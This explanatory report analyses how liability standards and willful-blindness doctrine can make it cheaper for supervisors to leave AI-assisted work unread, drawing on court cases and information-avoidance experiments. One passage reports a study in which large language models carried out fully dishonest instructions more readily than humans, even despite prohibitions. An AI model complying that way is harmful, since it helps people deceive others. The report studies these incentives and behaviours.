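# How liability rules can reward supervisors for not looking at AI-assisted work

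## How a liability rule can make it cheaper not to look

A supervisor, in this report, is anyone legally answerable for work they did not do themselves, such as a law partner who signs a brief that an associate drafted or a hospital doctor who signs off on a scan that software read first. As AI systems do more of the drafting, supervisors have more output to sign and must decide how much of it to check. Some liability rules make a supervisor's responsibility depend on what the supervisor knew. Under such a rule, a supervisor can benefit from strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would put them at a disadvantage.

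Take a manager at a firm that surveys houses for buyers. An AI system turns the surveyors' notes and photographs into reports, which reach her in batches. She knows from experience that one batch in ten contains a serious error, say a clean verdict on a roof that needs replacing, and that the error costs a buyer $100,000. Reviewing a batch costs $500 in staff time and catches 80 percent of the errors. Fixing an error costs $5,000, because a surveyor has to go back to the house. If nobody reviews the batch, the buyer manages to trace the loss to her 30 percent of the time. Otherwise the buyer blames the weather, or gives up. (The numbers are invented, but nothing about them is exotic.)

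If everyone's costs are counted, she should review the batch. Leaving it unreviewed causes an expected loss of $10,000, while reviewing it brings the total to $2,900: $500 for the review, $400 in expected repairs and $2,000 in losses from the errors she misses. Whether reviewing is also cheaper for her depends on the liability rule she works under.

### What a court asks about the supervisor

The most forgiving standard holds a supervisor liable only if she actually knew of the error. The U.S. Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" literally in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). A federal pension statute gave employees six years to sue over bad investments, but only three once they had "actual knowledge" of the breach. Christopher Sulyma had received notices describing his plans' hedge fund holdings and had visited the website that hosted many of those notices,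 but he testified that he did not remember reading them. The court unanimously held that a person does not necessarily know what is in a document he received but never read. Sulyma was the one suing, and the ruling concerns a single statute, but a liability rule that treated knowledge the same way would give a manager a reason to leave AI-assisted work unread.

The same opinion describes a contrasting standard, constructive knowledge, under which courts sometimes attribute knowledge to a person who failed to learn what a reasonably diligent person would have learned. Leaving a file unopened doesn't help a supervisor under this standard, because the court asks what an ordinary review would have found.

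Recklessness falls between the two. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. So a supervisor can be reckless without knowing about the particular error, but she must have known about the risk. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which applies these categories to firms that use AI, suggests that running a high-stakes system with no validation would arguably be evidence of a gross departure.

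In a negligence case, the court asks whether the manager took the care a reasonable person would have taken, regardless of her state of mind. Criminal negligence under the Code again requires a gross departure from that standard, but an ordinary suit for damages does not. Reasonable people guard only against what they can foresee, and how much of an AI system's behavior is foreseeable is disputed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) stresses that an AI agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, many of which its user could not have predicted. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats invented text as a foreseeable engineering risk, so a lawyer who files it cannot claim it was unforeseeable. A manager who knows that one batch in ten is bad would also struggle to make that claim.

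Under strict liability, a supervisor pays for harm caused by an error in her work, whether or not she was at fault. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American courts adopted this rule for defective products partly because victims struggled to prove that manufacturers had been careless. The paper describes the rule as a viable option for AI systems whose failures can't be traced to a particular human mistake.

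### Why a review leaves evidence

All of these standards require proof, and in an American lawsuit much of it comes from discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, including its internal findings. Confidential legal advice is mostly exempt, but a manager's working notes usually aren't. If she writes "roof on page 6 looks wrong" in the margin of a report, the buyer's lawyer will probably read it, and the note shows both that the error was there and that she saw it.

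Even without notes, there is evidence of what a supervisor knew. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in Sulyma's case that lawyers can question people under oath about what they read, and can prove knowledge from circumstantial evidence. Shnitser, in *Opinion analysis*, read the ruling as a roadmap for using the data websites collect when people engage with electronic documents. Software that logs who opened an AI draft, and for how long, produces the same sort of data about supervisors.

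Records can also protect a defendant. The False Claims Act penalizes people who knowingly submit false claims to the US government, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and recklessness. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the test is what the defendant actually believed, not what a reasonable person might have believed. Hagan, Mitchell and Wheeler, in *The Supreme Court Clarifies the Meaning of "Knowingly"*, concluded that documentation made at the time is important. A manager who wrote down why she thought a batch was sound can show that record to the court, but if she wrote down her doubts and released the batch anyway, the record is the other side's best evidence.

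### The same batch under each rule

Under a rule that creates liability only for actual knowledge, the manager owes nothing if she leaves the batch unopened, whatever happens to the buyer. If she reviews it, she pays $500 and has an 8 percent chance of finding an error (a 10 percent chance that there is one, times an 80 percent chance that she catches it). She will fix any error she finds, since that costs $5,000 and leaving it would mean a 30 percent chance of paying $100,000. These repairs add $400 on average, so looking costs her $900 more than not looking, and would still cost her $400 more if the review were free.

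A recklessness standard can instead reward a manager for not learning the error rate. This manager knows the rate, so a court could well find that she disregarded a substantial risk by releasing the batch unread. If she then answers for the errors a review would have caught, her expected liability is 8 percent times 30 percent times $100,000, or $2,400, which is more than the $900 cost of a review. But a manager who never asked for the error rate has no known risk to disregard, so her expected liability returns to $0 unless a court treats the avoidance itself as knowledge under the doctrine of willful blindness. Under a constructive knowledge standard, skipping the review has an expected cost of $2,400 whether or not she asked for the rate, and the court doesn't have to determine why she didn't ask.

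Strict liability with a review before release gives the clearest result. Not looking costs her $3,000, while looking costs $1,500: $500 for the review, $400 for repairs and $600 for missed errors that buyers trace to her. A fake review wouldn't help her, because her liability doesn't depend on whether she reviewed anything. But if buyers could trace fewer than about 11 percent of errors to her, not looking would be cheaper again, even though the buyers' losses would be just as large. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the general result that people who deploy AI check too little whenever they bear less than the full cost of its failures.

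If the supervisor reviews the files after release, the buyers have already bought their houses and nobody can undo the harm. But the review still leaves a record, and for each error she finds, that record raises the chance of tracing from 30 to 90 percent. Looking then costs $8,300 ($500 for the review, $7,200 for the errors she finds and $600 for those she misses), while leaving the files shut costs $3,000. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman analyzed the corporate version of this problem, in which a firm that investigates itself raises its odds of punishment.

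If she doesn't look at that point, the firm loses a chance to learn. It will run the same AI system on next week's houses, and last week's mistakes are the best guide to what the system gets wrong. The $8,300 deters that learning too. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, follow the economist Louis Kaplow in holding that information is valuable only if it arrives before the decision, which is right only for a single batch. The cost of looking late also depends heavily on timing. If a warning and a second survey, at the same $5,000, could still save the buyer, a late look would cost the same $1,500 as an early one.

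Under a negligence rule, a real review costs the supervisor $900, because she does not pay for errors that slip through if she took reasonable care. Skipping the review costs her $2,400. She could also open the file, scroll to the bottom and tick the box, which takes, say, $5 of her time. If the court cannot distinguish this perfunctory review from a real one, she pays only the $5, and the buyers are no safer than before. The real review becomes cheaper for her only if she thinks the chance of being exposed is above about 37 percent.

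| Rule | Not looking | Looking | Cheapest for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only actual knowledge creates liability | $0 | $900 | Not looking |
| Recklessness, error rate known to her | $2,400 | $900 | Looking |
| Recklessness, error rate unknown to her | $0 | $900 | Not looking |
| Constructive knowledge | $2,400 | $900 | Looking |
| Strict liability, review before release | $3,000 | $1,500 | Looking |
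| Strict liability, review after release | $3,000 | $8,300 | Not looking |
| Negligence, court can spot a fake review | $2,400 | $900 | Looking |
| Negligence, court cannot spot one | $2,400 | $900 | A $5 perfunctory review |

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) doubts that a court would spot oversight that exists only on paper. Outsiders can see that a firm assigned someone to oversee an AI system and trained them, but not whether that person could and would overrule it. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and so has a stake in the subject, but the point is hard to dispute, since a signature looks the same whether the review took forty minutes or four seconds.

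Economists had worked out part of this well before generative AI. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary of the early work, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) and a companion paper by Kaplow and Shavell both found that strict liability leads people to learn as much about their risks as is best for society. Kaplow and Shavell thought negligence leads people to learn too much, because meeting the standard frees them from liability entirely, while Shavell concluded that the effect depends on the details of the rule.

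Insurance can undo much of this. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when people can buy insurance, learning about a risk can leave them worse off under both strict liability and negligence. They also cite evidence that American physicians rarely pay malpractice claims themselves. If an insurer pays the house surveyor's claims and never asks about her reviews, she again chooses between paying $900 to review and paying nothing, at least until the premium comes up for renewal.

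Three questions account for the differences in the table, and they apply to real disputes as well as invented ones:

1. Does ignorance protect the supervisor?
2. Does looking add to the supervisor's exposure?
3. Can an outsider tell a real review from a perfunctory one?

A liability rule can remove one incentive not to look but leave another in place. For example, strict liability holds supervisors responsible even for problems they didn't know about, but once the work is released, it still penalizes them for looking.

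### The Barcelona model of double-checking

The example treats the AI system as fixed and has only one person making choices. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, adds a developer who decides how accurate to make the system. The decision-maker in the paper chooses between a safe action worth nothing and a risky one worth V. With probability q, the risky action turns out badly and does harm H, larger than V, to somebody else. The decision-maker then also loses d in reputation. In the March 2026 revision, one example of a decision-maker is a lawyer choosing between settling a case and taking it to trial.

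An AI system recommends one of two actions. With probability p it is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it is equally likely to recommend either action. The decision-maker can pay k to double-check, which exposes an unreliable recommendation with probability m and never flags a reliable one. Most of the analysis concerns actions so dangerous that nobody should take them unless the AI recommends them.

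When the decision-maker is liable, his incentives to check and to act are exactly right. With a poor AI he takes the safe option, with a middling one he double-checks a favorable result before acting on it, and with a very accurate one he acts without checking. Checking is worthwhile at all only if m/k ≥ q(H + d) / (V[q(H + d) − V]), meaning that the check is effective enough relative to its cost. With the paper's illustrative values (V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8, k = 0.2), its formulas imply that he double-checks whenever p is between about 14 and 89 percent. The drawback is that the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because users cannot see that spending and the developer never pays for harm.

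Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest but makes the decision-maker's checking worse. If reputation matters little to him (qd below V), he follows every favorable recommendation and never checks. If it matters a lot, he may check too little or too much, or avoid risks worth taking. If nobody is liable, only reputation restrains the decision-maker and the developer has no reason to invest, which combines the faults of both regimes.

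The regime closest to negligence makes the decision-maker liable unless he double-checks, in which case the developer pays. This produces more checking than is efficient, some of it for show. If a court can verify that he checked but not what he found, and his reputation is not much at stake, then over a range of accuracy he runs the check and takes the risky action even when he learns that the recommendation is worthless. For low-risk actions, De Chiara and colleagues find that even when a court can see the result, checking purely to shift liability becomes more attractive as the check gets worse at finding errors, because a weak check is less likely to turn up the fact that would leave him liable.

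The model of De Chiara and colleagues partly matches the house survey example. Liability for the decision-maker corresponds to strict liability before release, and both favor looking. Developer liability works like the knowledge-only rule, because a user who provably discovers a bad recommendation can no longer make the developer pay. The check done for show resembles the $5 tick but costs more. Nothing in the model corresponds to the $8,300 result, because someone always compensates the victim in full and the check always comes before the act. De Chiara and colleagues also find that once AI is accurate enough, it is better to stop relying on the user's checks and make the developer liable, a conclusion the house survey example lacks.

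### Other reasons work goes unread

An unopened file is weak evidence that a manager avoided looking in order to escape liability, because she may have had four hundred batches to review in one afternoon. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that, in some cases, a court dividing the blame ask whether conditions allowed meaningful human judgment. Under that approach, an overloaded supervisor is less at fault than an idle one. Raising the penalty for ignorance would not give her more time to review. It may be worth asking who set the quota, though, since an employer can deliberately leave its supervisors too little time to look.

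Misplaced trust is a different problem, because the supervisor often does look at the work. Bauer cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer, accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a failure of judgment, so a liability rule that rewards opening the file would not address it.

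In honest triage, a supervisor skips the work least likely to be wrong. If fewer than about one batch in 150 contained errors, reviewing the house surveys would cost more than it saved, and the manager would be right to spend the $500 elsewhere. This case falls in the top range of the Barcelona model, where acting without checking is efficient.

Imagining different facts helps separate the motives. If review were free and instant, the overloaded manager would read the batch. If the trusting manager saw the true error rate, she would start to check, as would the manager doing triage if the rate had gone up. None of these changes would make a strategic manager check under a knowledge-only rule, because she is avoiding the $5,000 repair that follows from finding something. Real supervisors can be both overloaded and glad of it, and a court has only the unopened file as evidence.

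## Experiments on people who choose not to know

The manager in the house survey example works out what looking would cost her and decides accordingly, but real people may not. Behavioral economists have spent about two decades testing whether people avoid information to escape responsibility, mostly with a game in which nobody can be sued. A player who doesn't look escapes only guilt or the disapproval of whoever is watching.

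### A free button that many people leave alone

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, paired strangers and let one, the decider, choose between two options. Option A paid the decider $6 and the other player $1. Option B paid each player $5. In the baseline, the decider saw all four numbers, and 74 percent of deciders chose B, giving up a dollar so that the other player would get four more.

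A second group of deciders saw only their own payments, still $6 for A and $5 for B. They knew there was an even chance that the other player's payments were swapped, so that A was better for both players. Before choosing, they could click a button to see, for free, which game they were in, but 44 percent never clicked. When the players' interests conflicted, only 37 percent of deciders chose B, half the baseline rate.

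Larson and Capra (2009) break that figure down in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a replication with the same main title. In the conflicting game, everyone who had not clicked took the $6, while 75 percent of those who had clicked chose B. The deciders who looked were therefore about as generous as the baseline group, and the whole drop came from those who did not look.

Clicking was free, but half the time it revealed a conflict, and a decider who then felt bound to choose B lost a dollar. For someone who would feel bound in this way, clicking cost 50 cents on average, much as a free review would still cost the house survey manager $400 in repairs. Unlike the manager, the decider could have seen the conflict and kept the $6 anyway, without consequence.

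The experiment was small, with 19 deciders in the baseline and 32 in the hidden version. Some people may also have left the button unpressed for reasons other than wanting to stay ignorant. Pressing it takes effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge a harmful omission more kindly than a harmful act. Larson and Capra removed most of these reasons by giving 54 students folders instead of computers. Each decider had to open one of two folders, one marked as revealing the other player's payments and the other as not revealing them. Both took the same effort to open, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen which. Even so, 53 percent opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and in the conflicting game the share choosing B fell from 78 percent to 22 percent.

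The replication differed from the original in one result: 60 percent of the deciders who looked and found a conflict took the larger payment anyway, compared with 25 percent in the original. The gap is not statistically significant with so few people, but Larson and Capra suggest it arose because the other player could not know whether the decider had looked. A supervisor whose software logs every file she opens would find it harder to hide that she had looked.

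### The pooled results

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of this game. Forty percent of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and the share of generous choices fell by 15.6 percentage points when avoiding it was possible. The drop was from 55 percent of people being generous when they were given the facts to 39 percent when they had to ask, according to *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers.

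The results behind these averages vary widely. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) covers 14 published studies that used the original game, with ignorance rates from 16 to 73 percent. Across all 14, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 percent) stayed ignorant. The paper also lists null results, including some from studies with Norwegian participants and studies of charitable donations. But the effect extends beyond American students. *Reluctant altruism* (Vu and Molho, 2025) describes an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, in which generosity was 20 points lower on average when the information was hidden.

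Incentives explain some of the variation in how often people look. According to Grossman and Hua, people look more often when information is cheaper and when being fair costs them less. (In the house survey example, the cost of being fair is the $5,000 repair.) Time pressure increases ignorance, which is a concern for a manager with four hundred batches to review. According to a British Psychological Society digest, 20 to 40 percent of participants in some of the studies Vu and colleagues pooled said they would pay to remain ignorant, which is hard to attribute to laziness.

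### An excuse, or just inattention?

Vu and colleagues do not estimate how many of the 40 percent who stayed ignorant wanted an excuse and how many weren't paying attention. Their evidence that self-image plays a role is that people who asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received it without asking. They argue that if confusion or laziness were the only reasons for not clicking, those who clicked would be typical participants and would be generous at the typical rate. Since those who clicked were more generous, the argument concludes that ignorance must be at least partly a way to avoid judging oneself.

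This is weaker evidence of excuse-seeking than it looks. A person who will take the $6 regardless has no use for the information. If such people skip the button, those who press it will be more generous than average even if nobody is looking for an excuse. If some generous people also overlook the button, total generosity falls too.

Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) raise a second problem in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*. Once the other player's payments are hidden, players have no good reason to choose $5 over $6. Anyone who stays ignorant will therefore probably make the selfish choice, whatever their reason for staying ignorant.

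In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) ran a better test by paying the decider's share to another participant and keeping everything else the same. A person dividing money between two strangers has no selfishness to hide, so any avoidance that remains must have another cause. Across six studies with 6,421 people, much of the avoidance remained. Concern for self-image led some people to avoid information in every study, but its effect was less than half the usual estimate, which is the share of people who avoid information minus the share who act selfishly when they have it. The result also held when Exley and Kessler raised the stakes tenfold, though only from 60 cents to $6.

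Tho Pesch and colleagues followed the same 878 online workers through several versions of the decision over ten days. In one version, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they chose between a fair and an efficient split for two charities. In the last, one option was clearly better for one charity and made no difference to the other.

| Decision | Plausible reasons for not looking | Stayed ignorant | Shift in choices when ignorance was possible |
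|---|---|---|---|
| Own money or a charity's | Excuse, dislike of hard choices, inattention | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Two charities, fair or efficient | Dislike of hard choices, inattention | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Two charities, one option plainly better | Inattention | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

About one in seven people in the last row didn't look, even though they had no money at stake and no dilemma to avoid.

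Tho Pesch and colleagues sorted the cases of ignorance in the first row by comparing each person's behavior across the three decisions. About 41 percent came from people who stayed ignorant only when their own money was involved, which fits the excuse theory. Another 19 percent came from people who avoided both hard choices, and 33 percent from people who never looked. Only 21 percent of the ignorance passes a stricter test for excuse-seeking, which also requires that the person gave generously when informed and selfishly when not. Exley and Kessler's method gives 9 percent on the same data.

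These numbers don't measure motive directly, and fewer people stayed ignorant in this experiment than in most others. Less generous and less conscientious participants were also more likely to drop out. Still, wanting an excuse seems to explain some of the ignorance in this game, but probably not most of it.

A penalty for ignorance may have little effect on people who never noticed there was anything to look at, but changing how the information is presented can help. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, far fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to ask not to see the information. Software could apply the same idea by showing a supervisor the doubtful passages first and making her click to skip them.

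The effect of defaults is partly strategic, though. Grossman and Hua report that when ignorance no longer works as an excuse for selfishness, people readily click past a default that would keep them ignorant.

### How other people judge someone who didn't look

Ignorance protects a person from blame only if others accept it as an excuse. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, added a third player to the game, who saw the decision and the resulting payments and could then punish the decider. When the outcome was unfair, the third players punished deciders who had stayed ignorant less than those who had looked and made the same choice. When the outcome was fair, they punished the ignorant ones more. They evidently thought not looking was wrong in itself, but less wrong than knowingly doing harm.

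So people who caused harm without looking were punished less than people who caused it knowingly. A rule that creates liability only for actual knowledge is even more lenient. People who didn't look but happened to cause no harm received extra punishment, which has almost no equivalent in a suit for damages. A buyer whose roof turns out to be sound has no reason to sue, even if nobody read the survey.

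Jurors have a harder job than these third players, who could see who had looked. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues gave ordinary people short descriptions of harmful acts and varied the mental state of the person responsible, using the categories of the *Model Penal Code*. Participants could tell purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct apart, but could not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct.

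Deliberate ignorance is close to the line between recklessness and knowledge, because a supervisor who suspects a problem but doesn't open the file is aware of a risk but has avoided certainty. If jurors blur the two categories, her lack of certainty may protect her less than the legal definitions imply. Researchers have since run mock-jury studies on doctors who use AI, in which jurors must also decide how to weigh the AI's opinion.

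Observers who cannot punish seem to have much less effect. In the 20-country experiment that Vu and Molho describe, the researchers published some participants' choices online under pseudonyms, and donations hardly changed.

### Giving a machine a vague goal

A supervisor can also distance herself from wrongdoing at the start of a task by how she gives instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025, *Nature*) tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting higher numbers, which gave them a reason to lie.

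About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. Among those who wrote explicit rules for which number to report for each roll, about 75 percent were honest. Among those who only set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12 and 16 percent were honest.

Nobody hid any information in this experiment. A person who set the machine's goal to profit could guess what it would do, but never had to tell it to lie. Similarly, a manager might tell an AI system to clear the backlog by Friday and say nothing about roofs. If the reports turn out to be bad, she didn't order the error, which helps her under a rule based on actual knowledge but not under strict liability.

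Köbis and colleagues also had people give instructions in ordinary language, some to human agents and some to large language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A supervisor whose machine complies doesn't get the warning, hard to forget, that she would get from a human assistant who balked at the order. The participants faced no penalty for what their machines reported, so the study shows how tempting vague instructions are when they carry no legal risk, but not how well liability would deter them.

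### From a dollar to a lawsuit

These games differ greatly from work in a law firm or a hospital, most obviously because a supervisor there can lose a license or a great deal of money. It isn't clear whether these higher stakes make supervisors more or less likely to look. They are a reason to look under a negligence rule, but if the rule punishes only knowledge, they make it more dangerous to find something and then fail to fix it.

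The experiments also differ from supervision in their anonymity. In most of the studies that Vu and colleagues pooled, the players never interacted and the researchers could not tell who had made which choice. A supervisor signs her own name, often for a client she knows, which should make her more careful unless nobody checks anything beyond the signature.

The players also had no duty to press the button, whereas checking the work is part of a supervisor's job. An online experiment by Hoeft added an authoritative norm to a game with hidden payments that players could look up. Whatever the norm required, participants followed it without searching for information that they considered important when there was no norm. If people treat professional duties the same way, supervisors may read a draft if their duty is to read it, but may sign it without reading if their duty is only to sign.

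Researchers could test the house survey problem more closely by paying people to approve AI-written reports and fining them for errors they let through. One group would be fined only for errors they had seen, and another for every error. If the first group opened fewer reports, the liability rule would be the likely cause. A third group would face no fines, to show how many reports people leave unread anyway.

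## Willful blindness in Jewell and Global-Tech

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, American courts often treat a person who suspected a fact and deliberately avoided confirming it as having known it. If courts counted only actual knowledge, any rule that requires knowledge would reward a supervisor for leaving a file closed. Federal courts in New York mostly call the doctrine conscious avoidance, and those in the western states call it deliberate ignorance. Several of the leading cases involve drugs hidden in cars, but the test that came out of them now also applies to some business disputes.

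### The compartment in Jewell's car

The best-known case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As a judge retold the facts in the same court's *United States v. Heredia* (2007), a man in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell's friend declined to take part, but Jewell accepted, although he thought the car probably held something illegal. He checked the glove compartment, the trunk and under the front seat, found nothing, and concluded that border officers wouldn't find anything either. He also saw, but did not try to open, a secret compartment in the trunk that held 110 pounds of marijuana.

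The drug laws applied only to someone who acted "knowingly", and Jewell testified that he did not know the marijuana was there. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict him anyway if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than certain of. It also argued that if only positive knowledge counted, ignorance would be a defense, and drug traffickers would exploit it. Jurors could not prevent this by inferring knowledge from the circumstances, because many couriers can truthfully testify that they don't know what they are carrying, and a jury that believed them would have to acquit.

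Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court and later a Supreme Court justice, dissented with three colleagues. He preferred the definition in the *Model Penal Code*, under which a person knows a fact if he "is aware of a high probability of its existence", unless he actually believes the opposite. Measured against that definition, Kennedy found three defects in the jury instruction:

- It did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car held drugs. Kennedy imagined a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. The child may be determined not to learn what is inside before he gets home, but he is innocent unless he has reason to think it holds drugs.
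- It did not tell jurors to acquit if Jewell actually believed there were no drugs. They might therefore have convicted him because a reasonable man would have searched harder, which is a negligence standard.
- It allowed a conviction even if Jewell was "not actually aware" of the drugs. Kennedy thought true ignorance, however unreasonable, could never satisfy a statute that requires knowledge.

Kennedy's first two points have largely prevailed. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, requires both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance. It bars a finding of knowledge if the defendant actually believed otherwise or was simply "negligent, careless, or foolish". The third point is still in dispute.

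### What Heredia settled about motive

Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson when border agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, packed in dryer sheets. She had smelled detergent and had not believed her aunt's story about spilled fabric softener. Her mother, who had no job, was nervous and carrying a lot of cash. Heredia admitted suspecting drugs, but said she did so only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

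She argued that the government should have to prove she stayed ignorant in order to have a defense if police caught her. Three other federal appeals courts had adopted such a requirement. The Ninth Circuit rejected it, holding that suspicion and deliberate avoidance are enough. It reasoned that people with a good excuse don't need a separate motive test, because someone who avoids the truth under coercion, in an emergency or without a "meaningful choice" does not do so deliberately.

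Saving money is therefore no defense for supervisors in the western states. A manager who strongly suspects that a report is wrong and skips the check to stay within budget has still deliberately avoided the truth. A manager with four hundred batches to review in an afternoon has a better argument, since she may have had no meaningful choice, but it is unclear how far that argument would get her. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result in Heredia's case but wanted a motive requirement, wrote that he was not sure what a lack of meaningful choice meant or how a jury could apply it.

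The ruling also explained when a judge should give jurors a conscious avoidance instruction. Jurors consider it only if they reject the claim that the defendant actually knew, so the judge must first ask whether they could reasonably reject that claim and still find willful blindness. Prosecutors can therefore argue both that a supervisor knew and that, if she didn't, she deliberately avoided finding out. The comment on the model instruction lists cases well outside drug smuggling, including one about health care fraud and one in which the defendant knew condominium ceilings very probably contained asbestos.

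### The copied fryer

The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in a civil case in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outer surface stays cool. In 1997 an American competitor, Sunbeam, ordered fryers from Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no U.S. patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design.

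SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe the patent by selling the copies. The Supreme Court held that this kind of liability requires knowledge that the sales infringe a patent. Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. A lower court had ruled against Pentalpha because it deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. By eight votes to one, the justices rejected that test as too loose but upheld the verdict under a stricter one:

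1. The defendant personally believed it highly probable that the fact was true.
2. The defendant deliberately did something to avoid finding out.

The justices wrote these requirements to exclude recklessness and negligence. A willfully blind defendant "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts", whereas a reckless one knows only of a risk. The lower court's test failed both requirements because it accepted a "known risk" instead of a high probability and "deliberate indifference" instead of active efforts to avoid knowing.

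Pentalpha met both requirements. It had researched the market and copied SEB's fryer because the technology was valuable. Its chief executive, John Sham, held many U.S. patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack U.S. patent markings. The justices found it most telling that Sham didn't tell the lawyer the fryer was a copy, and they could think of no reason for this except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability. When asked whether the lawyer would have done better had he known, Sham answered only that patent searches aren't easy.

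Pentalpha did commission a review and got a signed letter, but the review was worthless because the reviewer lacked important information. A supervisor could do the same with AI-assisted work by asking a colleague to approve a draft without mentioning that the system has been inventing figures all week. The colleague's signature would then be evidence against the supervisor, at least if the plaintiff can prove what she left out.

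### Four supervisors

Suppose a law penalizes anyone who knowingly sends a house buyer a false survey. Four managers each approve an AI-written report that wrongly describes a roof as sound, and none of them has read it.

| What the manager did | Believed the report was probably false? | Deliberately avoided finding out? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a warning unread | Yes, if she could tell what it was about | Yes | Liable |
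| Switched off alerts after the first alarming one | Yes, if the first alert pointed to the same fault | Yes | Liable for reports with that fault |
| Never installed alerts | Usually not | Usually not | Not liable |
| Approved a thousand reports a day with no particular suspicion | No | No | Not liable |

Deleting the warning is a deliberate act, so the first manager's case depends on what she believed when she did it. If the subject line was "Wrong roof in the Mill Lane report, do not send", she had good reason to think the report was false. If instead her software sent two hundred warnings a day and nearly all were false alarms, deleting one more might be careless, or even reckless, but she could honestly say she thought the report was probably fine.

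The second manager read the first alert, so she actually knew about that error. Whether she was willfully blind to later ones depends on what she learned from it. If she learned that the system passes any flat roof with missing photographs, she had reason to expect the same error in every such report, and switching off the alerts kept her from confirming it. If she learned only of a single mistyped address, she had almost no reason to expect an error in the next report. In practice, jurors would probably treat her switching off the alerts as evidence of what she feared. She might reply that the alerts were slowing her down, which could help her with jurors but is not a defense under the Ninth Circuit's rule.

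The third manager usually escapes a finding of willful blindness because she doesn't suspect a problem with any report, and declining to buy a tool is hard to describe as a deliberate action to avoid learning a specific fact. Failing to install alerts may well be negligent, but the Supreme Court said expressly that negligence is not enough.

An omission can still count, and Sham's most damaging act was withholding information. In an unpublished ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2016) upheld a deliberate ignorance instruction in the case of a man whom strangers had offered $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. He had ridden for hours in a van to a deserted beach at midnight, and a witness testified that people in the van had talked aloud about unloading marijuana. The judges held that failing to inquire in such circumstances can be deliberate ignorance. The third manager would be in similar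 trouble if a trial of the alert software had flagged most of her flat-roof reports and she had then declined to use the software.

Heavy use of AI makes managers like the fourth the most common. She meets neither requirement, even though she would readily admit that some of the reports she signs are wrong.

### Knowing that AI makes errors

A supervisor can be nearly certain that errors exist without suspecting any particular piece of work. Suppose that 1 percent of the fourth manager's reports are false and that the errors are independent of one another. The chance that all thousand of today's reports are sound is about one in 23,000, but the chance that any single report is false is only 1 percent. If the offense is knowingly sending a false report, the relevant figure is that 1 percent, which is far from a high probability of error.

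The judges in Heredia's case argued about this problem, using FedEx as an example. Kleinfeld worried that a rule without a motive requirement would make FedEx a felon, because it knows that some of its packages contain drugs and chooses not to open them. The majority answered that a tiny percentage of bad packages does not make it highly probable that any one package is bad. But FedEx may be liable if a package leaks white powder and the company fails to investigate.

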